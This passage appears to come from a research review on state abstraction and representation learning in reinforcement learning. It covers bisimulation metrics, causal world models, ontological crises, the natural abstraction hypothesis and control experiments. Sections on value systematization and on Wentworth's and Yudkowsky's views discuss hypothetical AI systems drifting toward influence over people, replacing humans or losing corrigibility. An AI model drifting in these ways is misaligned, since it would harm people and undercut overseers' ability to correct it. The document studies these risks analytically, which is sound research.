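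The theorem determines which variables to keep, but not how finely to divide each one. Suppose an agent draws a fresh card every turn and earns a reward of 1 if the card's number is odd. The number is an ancestor of the reward, so an abstraction based on the theorem keeps it in full. The coarsest bisimulation keeps only whether the number is odd or even. Both abstractions are safe for this reward, but the first also keeps information that a different reward might depend on.

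### Why the training environments must differ

The theorem assumes a known causal graph. A learner has to find the ancestors from data, and Zhang, Lyle and colleagues note that a single training environment may not be enough for this. They adapt invariant causal prediction, a method that relies on an effect's relation to its causes staying the same when something else in the environment changes, while its relation to a mere correlate often does not.

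Three training environments for the coin example illustrate the method.

| Environment | States (C,W,B) | Reward where there is a coin | Reward where there is a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | (0,0,0), (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| New background | (0,0,1), (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Coin away from the wall | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 |

The second environment shows that the background is irrelevant, but the coin and the wall still predict the reward equally well. No number of further backgrounds would distinguish them. The third environment does, because a wall now goes with a reward of 0 and a coin still goes with 1. How the training environments differ therefore matters more than how many there are. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues point to earlier studies in which agents trained by standard methods needed many thousands of environments before they generalized. Their approach is meant to need far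 fewer, provided the environments differ in the right variables.

The method finds the right variables with high probability in certain linear settings, where the predictions are weighted sums of the variables. For images and neural networks, a related technique learns features for which the same linear predictor is best in every training environment, but the exact guarantee does not extend to this case.

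### Reusing a representation for another reward

A representation may also have to work for a reward other than the one it was built for. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that a representation whose distances match the bisimulation metric contains information about all the causal ancestors of the reward. They conclude that it will work for any new reward whose causal ancestors are among those of the old one. A representation learned for walking should then work for running, since both rewards depend on forward velocity and whatever contributes to it. It should not work for picking up objects, because objects do not affect the walking reward and the representation will leave out information about them.

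In the proof, one variable changes. If that variable is not an ancestor of the reward, the distance between the old and new states is zero, so the representation maps them to the same point. If it is an ancestor, the distance can be positive, but it can also be zero. In the card game, for example, a representation built for a reward on odd numbers places 1 and 3 at the same point. A new reward for numbers of 3 or more has the same single ancestor, the number on the card, but no function of that representation can express it. Sharing ancestors is therefore not sufficient for transfer. The new reward must also depend only on distinctions that the old one required.

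### When the learned reward is wrong

As with the earlier theorems, a mistake in the reward carries over to the representation built for it. The metric shows how this happens when a learner takes the wall, W, to be the reward. The table compares two pairs of states under three possible learned rewards, assuming that the level ends after the next step. With c at 0.9, the distance is then one tenth of the difference in reward.

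| Learned reward | Distance if only the coin differs | Distance if only the wall differs |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 × W + 0.1 × C | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Under the reward W, bisimulation sorts the eight states into two groups, those with a wall and those without, and two of the four states in each group have a coin. Even if the designers then supply the correct reward for all eight states, the best single score for either group is 0.5. Every state's score is therefore off by 0.5, as it would be if the representation had merged all eight states. Correcting the objective would require learning a new representation.

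The mixed reward in the last row is nearly as wrong about what matters, but it is easier to repair. Exact bisimulation keeps both variables because both affect the reward, so the designers need only change the weights. Approximate merging with a tolerance between 0.01 and 0.09 drops the coin and keeps the wall, so changing the weights is no longer enough. A tolerance that would be harmless with the correct reward can make a small error in the learned reward permanent.

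Adding environments does not help if the learned reward also supplies the labels. When the designers move the coin away from the wall, a system that scores states by W still gives the wall 1 and the coin 0. The wall then predicts the labels perfectly in every environment, so invariant causal prediction wrongly identifies the wall as the cause of reward. The method needs true rewards from at least one environment in which the coin and the wall are apart.

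A representation trained to reconstruct the whole image would retain the coin, whatever the learned reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues argue against such representations because they also retain clouds, shadows and buildings, which can distract the agent from its task. Their argument is persuasive when the reward already identifies what is relevant, but while the reward is still in doubt, correcting it later may require some of the details that seem to be distractions.

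### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that consistently collected coins wherever the designers moved the coins and walls could not be relying on W. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves more generally that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a large enough set of shifts. Such a model consists of a graph showing which variables influence which, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

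In their setting, the agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the outcome. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for instance by fixing its value or by moving an object a set distance. A shift can also be a mixture of these interventions, each occurring with some probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practice under it. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must choose well there without first trying random decisions.

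In almost every task, if the agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, those policies determine the causal model of all the utility's ancestors. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate model. The errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such shifts.

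The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that influence utility.
- No single policy is optimal in every environment.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

"Almost every task" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much utility fluctuates but not its average.

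Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through an example that shows how behavior reveals a causal model. An agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1 and earns 1 point for a correct guess. (The text defines the utility slightly differently, but the calculation rewards a match.) An experimenter wants to know whether another variable, X, influences Y. With X fixed at 0, the agent guesses 0. The experimenter then mixes in a second intervention that forces Y to be 1, and looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its guess. This happens when the first intervention has a probability of 5/7. At that point both guesses are equally good, so

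5/7 × P(Y = 0 | X = 0) = 1/2

and P(Y = 0 | X = 0) is 0.7. The same procedure with X fixed at 1 gives 0.1. Since the probabilities differ, X influences Y, and the experimenter has learned this without observing Y. Repeating the procedure for the causes of X, and then for their causes, recovers the model step by step.

In this example the agent's guess also influences X, which Richens and Everitt's first assumption does not allow in general. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that the assumption is unnecessary, although their algorithm does not recover the probabilities of variables that the decision affects directly. Their result covers only optimal policies. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) applies the approach to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

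The theorems of Richens and Everitt and of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues both concern the ancestors of the reward, but they assume different shifts. When only irrelevant variables change, the agent needs to keep only the ancestors. When the ancestors can change, the agent also needs to know how they influence one another. A robust agent can therefore use a coarse representation of anything that doesn't affect its utility, but it has much less freedom to simplify what does.

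The utility need not be the intended one. An agent that reached walls reliably after every shift would need a model of what influences walls, but that model could leave out coins. A causal model can support good policies for any utility defined over its variables, so designers could redirect this agent to coins only if its model included them. Low regret on the true reward would rule out the mistake, but establishing that requires testing the agent against that reward under the relevant shifts.

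### How much detail competence requires

Adapting to every possible local intervention is a severe requirement, and later work has asked what weaker kinds of competence imply. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal consists of up to n sub-goals, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P to within

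√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n at 50 and δ at 0.1, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.11. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible. An agent can therefore be competent at many goals and still ignore rare events, including ones that would matter greatly to the people involved. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn the transition probabilities at all.

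Richens and colleagues also conclude from comparing their result with the earlier one that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which influences the other, but it needs to know this when an intervention changes one of them separately. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain a model.

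Optimizing for a single goal requires much less information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about the environment, for n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action in each state. A full model of the same environment would need a separate distribution of outcomes for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

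The model can also be coarser if the agent acts at a coarser level. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that choose among abstract actions, such as picking up a block, rather than setting the angle of each joint. It proves that a competent agent must encode a model of the actions that are likely to work in each state, but need not model the others. Searching over fewer actions is much faster. For a task that takes six actions, 5 options at each step give about 16,000 sequences, while 20 options give 64 million. But if the smaller set lacks an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability, which preserves most of the speed and allows the search to recover from an omission.

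An agent sometimes has to remember a distinction that it can't see in the current state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that must work out from experience which environment they are in. Suppose that two floors look identical but one is slippery, and that a robot must brake early on one and late on the other. The paper proves that a robot that does well on both must have different memories when it reaches the braking point. For example, suppose that any near-optimal robot has at least a 0.9 probability of reaching that point after five steps, and that braking wrongly loses 1 point. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the robot's total loss is at most 0.1, someone who could see only its memory could guess the floor correctly at least 88% of the time. Environments with different dynamics don't always need separate representations,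 however. If driving slowly worked almost as well on both floors, the robot could represent them as the same.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for agents that do well on average rather than in every case. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose its memory merges two histories, and an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. Whatever it bets, its average chance of winning is 0.5 instead of a possible 0.8, a relative loss of 37.5%. If such pairs make up a tenth of the tests, the agent loses at least 3.75% overall. The loss is large when the two histories call for opposite, confident bets, and small when the odds are close to even or the tests rarely include such pairs.

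Nayebi also shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must divide the tested histories into the same groups. The coarsest adequate memory is therefore unique on those histories. The result does not extend to untested histories because, Nayebi writes, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". In the coin example, two minimal agents could therefore group the original two states identically even though one sorts by coin and the other by wall.

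## Arguments about agents whose concepts change

The agents in the theorems can merge detailed states, but the set of detailed states is fixed. An agent that keeps learning may replace the set itself, as people did when they replaced a theory of solid objects with one of atoms. A goal that refers to the old states may then have no definite meaning, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated the goal into its new terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains and how it behaves.

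In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its rule for computing temperature took the finest level of the old model as input, so the rule has no input in the new model.

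Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own observations, because the set of possible observations does not change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes a mapping φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, a probability distribution over states t in the old one. The new state's value is then an average of old values:

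U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t

To find φ, the method searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that make each model as good a substitute for the other as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. This is a relaxed form of bisimulation that compares two models instead of two states. The method scores a pair of mappings by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, over all actions and observations.

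In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best mapping de Blanc found, with rounded probabilities, and the resulting values. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

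| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, partly because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal carries over less cleanly. Only new square 4 should count if "square 3" meant one step from the right end, and only new square 3 should count if it meant two steps from the left end. The mapping gives full value to new square 4 and half value to new square 3, the middle square, although nobody decided that the middle square was worth half.

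Other features of the result are arbitrary too. The search started from random mappings, improved them in small steps, and reached different answers on different runs. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The total gives every action and the observations the same weight, and a different weighting might favor a different mapping. De Blanc describes the method as "ad-hoc" and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

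The method also has a more basic limit, which a better search would not remove. It matches the models by their predictions and ignores the goal. Suppose the right end turns out, in the new model, to be two places that look and behave alike, one of which the designers would hate. The mapping sends both to the old right end, so both get a value of 1. No improvement in the match between the models would reveal this merging error. Because every new value is an average of old ones, the agent can also never rate a discovery as better than the best state it already knew about, or worse than the worst.

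### The case for high-level values

People have kept caring about their friends through several changes in physical theory, possibly because their values never referred to the details that changed. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values are a function of variables in people's own models of the world, which people often do not observe directly. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of two worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures do not show. The person may rate the worlds about equally, despite preferring the one without the genocide.

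*Convergence of abstractions*, a short outline of a research direction, argues that to optimize for human values, an AI system probably needs sufficiently precise versions of the concepts in which people hold them. An objective about trees or friends has two advantages over one about particle positions. It does not treat a tree as a new object whenever its molecules move, which would be a splitting error, and it need not change when the theory of particles does. But it works only if the system has a concept that matches the human one and keeps that concept as it learns.

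### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is one proposed reason to expect such a match. Wentworth (2021) states it in two parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the high-level concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

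Noise and chaos make the distant effects of most details unpredictable. The exact position of one gas molecule soon becomes useless for predicting anything across the room, while the temperature of the gas remains useful. On this reasoning, a learner with limited memory does best to keep the few quantities that still carry information, and these are the same for every learner in that environment.

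Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related result about translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables, meaning variables that they infer instead of observing. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
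- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, two well-separated chunks give almost no information about each other.

If Bob's variable satisfies mediation, Alice's natural latent must be a function of it. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through Bob's variable, and each of them alone determines Alice's latent, so Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of each.

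The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Either batch is nearly always enough to tell whether the first had mostly heads or mostly tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average, where 1 bit is complete ignorance. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Because this bound is an average, it would allow perfect translation in 88% of cases and complete ignorance in the other 12%, which could be the cases that matter.

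The earlier example of a coin at the end of a level shows how distribution shift limits the guarantee. Let X₁ be whether there is a coin and X₂ whether there is a wall. In training they always agree, so "the end of the level" is a natural latent, which one agent could represent by the coin and another by the wall. Each can translate the other's concept perfectly. Once the designers move the coin, the two concepts no longer refer to the same place, so agents that could translate perfectly in training may not mean the same thing afterwards.

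### Objections to the hypothesis

The theorem depends on how the agents divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both on the left or both on the right. If the parts are the particles' positions, the side they are on is approximately a natural latent, because either position reveals it. An agent could instead divide the same information into the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. The distance does not reveal the side, so the side is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on a division, and they note that some distributions have no natural latent.

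The theorem also does not limit how hard the translation is to compute. An encrypted message can completely determine the original and still be useless to anyone without the key. Likewise, a human concept might be a function of an AI system's internal variables that nobody could feasibly compute. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem does not prove that a learner will use it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use it because it is the smallest variable that connects the two parts, but they offer this as an intuition.

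A different objection is that the concepts an agent learns depend on its goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) describes a game on a 6 × 6 grid of pixels, where the agent can turn any pixel black or white. One agent gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square. If both must use short programs, the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Neither division of the grid is coarser than the other. The first agent's perfect board would earn 18 of 36 points under the second agent's goal. Even a designer who knew the second goal but had to make each half a single color would earn at most 20, by making everything white.

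Wentworth replied under the post that a lack of convergence among agents with different goals would count against the hypothesis, but only if their tasks reward fairly general abilities and the agents acquire them. Agents with narrower abilities would typically use a subset of the natural concepts. Different senses should matter less as ability grows, since people have found uses for radio waves and infrared light without seeing them. The pixel game is too narrow to refute this version of the hypothesis. Even if this version is right, a narrowly trained system may use a subset that leaves out what people care about. The requirement for general abilities also makes the hypothesis hard to test on small systems.

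### Concepts that may not translate

The contrary view is that a capable system's concepts will be alien to people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Wentworth thinks most of their known differences follow from their disagreement on this point. He finds a 99% probability of doom reasonable if he assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis fails. He puts about 10–20% weight on Yudkowsky being basically right about this, as a personal judgment.

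In Wentworth's simplified version of the argument, people build systems far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts have no faithful translation into the systems' terms, so instructions cannot convey their intended meaning. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" around will apply its own version of the concept, and it may replace people with something that fits that version equally well but takes fewer resources. This is a merging error, because the system's concept does not distinguish people from their replacements. The whole outcome depends on this error. Wentworth adds that a translation is more likely to be very long than impossible, in which case training would have to instill it very precisely.

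A commenter under the post, apparently Yudkowsky, predicts a fair match for concepts that serve only to predict nature, such as electrons, and a growing mismatch for concepts that concern actions or depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, a system to which nothing feels like effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". The commenter places human values in this second group, along with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. If this is right, a high-level objective about trees could be stable while a high-level objective about respecting people's wishes was not.

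Another commenter objected that a system has to represent what people value to predict their behavior, even if those values depend on facts about human minds, but added that representing human values does not make a system pursue them. The reply attributed to Yudkowsky suggests that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system toward any concept its builders choose. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he does not expect ordinary training to do so either. He puts his hope in other methods, such as finding the right concept inside a system and redirecting the system's search toward that concept.

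### When a new concept reshapes an old value

A system could begin with recognizable human concepts and still revise its goals as it found more general ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) defines the term as learning to represent existing values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Ngo compares this to how Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. For a person, it might mean moving from many separate moral intuitions to utilitarianism, in which the only goal is to maximize welfare. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving existing values and goals.

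Systematizing values can turn out well or badly. A system that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over people. New situations may trigger the change, so a system could pass every test in training and systematize its values only after a distribution shift.

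Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. If a system that values acquiring resources is trained further where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo also argues that even a very intelligent system will have concepts at many scales, and that a value is simple if it is easy to state in concepts the system already uses. Simplifying a system's values therefore need not lead to goals about tiny physical structures.

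A critic in the comments argued that learning a more abstract concept does not change a lower-level value. An agent that cares about two friends, Alice and Bob, may find it useful to improve their country's economy, but only as a means, and it still cares about them for their own sake. To avoid the complications of human relationships, the critic proposed an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. When the agent learns what the gear does in the whole machine, its model of the gear itself remains correct, so it has no reason to change what it wants.

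Ngo answered that the agent might find its idea of the gear incomplete. As the gear wears down, or as repairs replace its atoms, the boundary between this gear and another becomes unclear. It may then be simpler to value "the gear that drives the piston". The critic regarded some of these cases as ontological crises, and others as the agent finding out what it had valued all along. The critic added that a preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to override the original value, and that having no values would be simplest of all.

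The table separates the cases by the gear to which each version of the value applies.

| What happens | "This gear" | "The gear that drives the piston" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns how the machine works | The original | The original |
| A mechanic swaps in a copy | The original, now outside the machine | The copy |
| Repairs gradually replace all the metal | Unclear | The repaired gear |
| Engineers replace the gears with a belt | The original, now outside the machine | None |

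The first row supports the critic. Both versions still apply to the same gear, and learning about the machine gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The third row supports Ngo, because the agent must extend its idea of "this gear" and the original value does not determine how. The last row shows that describing the gear by its function is not always safer. In the second row, both versions are clear but incompatible, and the right one depends on the designers. A factory owner would want the copy to turn, while a museum might want the original. Research on concept extrapolation studies how a trained system should extend a concept in such cases, and developers who train language models on broad principles face a similar problem.

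Ngo and the critic agree on much of this, including that an agent can adopt a broader goal purely as a means. They differ mainly on how often values are incomplete in the relevant way. Ngo thinks that almost all human values, and probably those of AI systems, concern things much more complex than a gear, which leaves more room for change. The critic accepts that simplification happens but thinks it matters less than ordinary translation between levels. The gear example cannot settle this disagreement, because one constructed case can prove that a level of description can fail, but not how often trained systems encounter such cases or how they respond.

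The evidence these writers cite does not supply a rate either. Wentworth and Lorell support shared concepts by pointing out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts people can recognize. This evidence makes a complete mismatch less likely. But it mostly concerns ordinary cases, and the disputed failures arise when familiar descriptions stop agreeing. In 2023, Ngo knew of no AI system that had clearly reorganized even its beliefs in this explicit way. The closest example was grokking, in which a neural network suddenly generalizes much better long after its performance on the training data has stopped improving.

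## Control experiments with representations learned from a known reward

The arguments about changing concepts rest mostly on constructed cases. Experiments with simulated robots and cars address a narrower question, but they measure whether an agent that discards irrelevant detail performs better in new surroundings. The agent receives the correct reward at every step, so nobody has to infer what the designers want.

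### How Deep Bisimulation for Control trains its encoder

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues built a training method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), on the bisimulation metric, which measures how much two states differ in their rewards and in where actions lead. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts recent camera images into a list of 50 numbers, and the policy sees only this list. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Training repeats five steps to make these distances match the metric:

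1. The agent encodes the current images, acts, and stores the images, the action, the reward and the next images in a memory.
2. The algorithm draws 128 stored steps at random and shuffles a copy of them, which pairs each step with another.
3. It updates the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two states in each pair moves toward a target.
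5. It trains a model to predict the next representation from the current one and the action.

The target in the fourth step is

|r₁ − r₂| + γ × W

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two stored steps, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions of what follows. The encoder's loss is the squared difference between the current distance and the target. The algorithm holds the target fixed during this update, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving the two representations.

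Suppose a robot has the same posture, takes the same action and gets the same reward in front of two different walls. An untrained encoder might place the two images 2 units apart, and the model might predict that the next images will also be 2 units apart. With γ at 0.99, the target distance is 1.98, so the encoder moves the images slightly closer. If the encoder reached the target distance in every round, the distance would shrink by 1% each time, and 37% would remain after 100 rounds.

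### Video backgrounds, new rewards and a highway

In 2020, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run or spin an object. They compared it with several other ways of training an encoder, including reconstructing the image. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a reconstruction method, generally did best. When colored circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's performance held steady while other methods began to decline, and with natural videos in the background it did substantially better than the rest. DBC also coped when the background changed between training and testing, with an agent trained only on circles and then tested on videos.

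They then froze an encoder trained for walking and used it to train new policies for standing and running. The encoder was sufficient for both, as their theorem on reusing a representation for another reward predicts. These were favorable cases, because all three rewards depend on the robot's own body. The tests did not include a reward for picking up objects, for which the theory predicts failure.

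The driving task used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. A car had to get as far as possible along a highway in 1,000 steps without hitting the barriers or 20 other vehicles. Encoders trained to reconstruct the image did poorly, as did those trained with a contrastive method, which learns by comparing similar and dissimilar data. The two strongest baselines were plain soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next representation.

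| | Soft actor-critic | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 meters) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance in meters | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove farthest and steered least, but it crashed harder than DeepMDP. The reward provided little incentive to avoid hard crashes, since a meter of progress earned 1 point and each newton-second of impact subtracted only 0.0001 points. If the crash figures use the same unit, DBC's average of 2,673 subtracted about 0.27 points, as much as 27 centimeters of progress earned. The comparison also used only three training runs per method, and even the best method failed in about three out of four episodes.

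### A larger comparison in 2025

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the benefit in such experiments comes from the distances themselves. They compared five methods that train an encoder on distances with two that do not, across 370 combinations of task and noise. The five were DBC, a variant that caps the size of the representation (DBC-normed), and the newer methods MICo, RAP and SimSR. The other two were DeepMDP and plain soft actor-critic, which the 2020 video tests did not include.

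DBC did worst of the seven methods. SimSR did best on most tasks where the agent receives numbers such as joint angles, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. But the settings in RAP's public code almost disable its distance training, and the two methods that don't use distances also did well.

The difficulty of the noise settings also differed from what earlier work had suggested. Grayscale videos, the usual test in this field, were not much harder than plain backgrounds for soft actor-critic and DeepMDP. All seven methods performed poorly when they were trained with still images in the background and then tested with new ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in training.

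Task scores do not reveal whether an encoder has filtered out the noise, so they also introduced a denoising factor. For each observation, they generate others with the same underlying state but different noise, and measure the average distance P between the representations. They also measure the average distance N between observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P)

If a change of noise moves the representation by 1 on average and a random change of situation moves it by 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores noise completely has a P of 0 and a factor of 1. The measure detects splitting errors but can miss merging errors, because an encoder can reach 1 while discarding most of what matters. In the coin example, if the background is the noise, an encoder that keeps only the wall and one that keeps only the coin both get a factor of 1.

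Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of the distances by training a separate encoder on the distance loss alone, while a soft actor-critic agent with its own encoder collected the data. The separate encoder filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next representation (self-prediction). Adding the distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve on self-prediction alone.

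Self-prediction was also crucial to SimSR's success. Because SimSR normalizes its representations, the researchers tried adding layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each representation to a common average and spread, to every method. The table shows the average of the scores they report for six tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Method | Distance loss | Self-prediction | Score without layer normalization | Score with it |
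|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalization, DeepMDP matches SimSR without using distances. DBC adds a distance loss to DeepMDP's reward-prediction and self-prediction losses, yet it scores 478 points lower than DeepMDP.

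These results are stronger evidence against using distances as a training signal than against bisimulation as a target, because predicting the reward and the next representation is another way to pursue the two conditions that define a bisimulation. The evidence comes only from simulated control tasks, mostly locomotion, with one underlying algorithm.

In theory, the distances may fail to remove noise because all five methods compare states under the agent's current policy, and even an optimal policy may respond to noise when two actions are equally good. Suppose one action earns 1 now, the other earns 1.11 on the next step, and γ is 0.9, so both are worth 1. An optimal policy could take the first action in front of a dark wall and the second in front of a light one. The immediate rewards then differ by 1, and the metric can separate two states that differ only in the color of the wall.

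### When training merges too much

Comparing states under the current policy can also cause large merging errors, especially when rewards are rare. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes how DBC's representation can collapse to a single point. If an untrained policy earns no reward in any state, all reward differences are 0, and so is the distance between every pair of states. The agent then can't learn to tell states apart until it finds a reward, and it may need to tell them apart to find one. The original metric avoids this problem because it takes the maximum over all actions, which includes rewards that the current policy never reaches.

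For deterministic tasks, they prove that the average distance between states equals their average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, when the metric weights the future by γ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and half of the states that the agent visits earn a reward of 1. Two random states then differ in reward half the time, so the average distance is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If only one state in 1,000 earns the reward, the average distance is about 0.2, which is 250 times smaller, although the layout of the task may not have changed.

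Distances can also grow without limit if the model's predictions are inaccurate. In the example of the robot in front of two walls, the target was 0.99 times the predicted distance. If the model overestimated distances by 10%, the target would be 1.089 times the current distance. After 50 rounds, two images that the agent should treat as identical would be about 70 times as far apart as at the start.

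Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies. They cap the size of the representation at a limit derived from the range of rewards. They give the agent a bonus for reaching states that its model predicts badly. They also train the encoder to infer which action led from one state to the next, so that it keeps information about what the agent can influence.

The researchers tested these changes on a pole-balancing task that rewarded only 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled even without distractions. Soft actor-critic solved the task until the researchers added irrelevant noise variables, but a version of DBC with the cap and the bonus succeeded even with the noise. In a second task, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, every method without the bonus earned close to zero reward. The last two remedies push the agent to explore, or to keep details, before the reward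 gives it a reason to. The paper also warns that discarding information that seems unrelated to a task could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations.

A merging error can occur even when rewards are plentiful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that works like two rooms with buttons. In the first room, the agent presses A, which earns 0, or B, which earns 1, with equal probability. In the second, it presses A or C with equal probability, and C also earns 1. The usual bisimulation metric gives the rooms a distance of zero because the average reward in both is 0.5. A policy that cannot distinguish the rooms cannot choose B in one and C in the other.

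Their revised metric compares the rewards for every pair of actions and averages the differences. The four pairs have differences of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward gap is 0.5 and the metric no longer treats the rooms as identical. But it also gives a gap of 0.5 between two copies of the first room that differ only in wallpaper. When the policy acts at random, the revision therefore removes a merging error but may introduce a splitting error.

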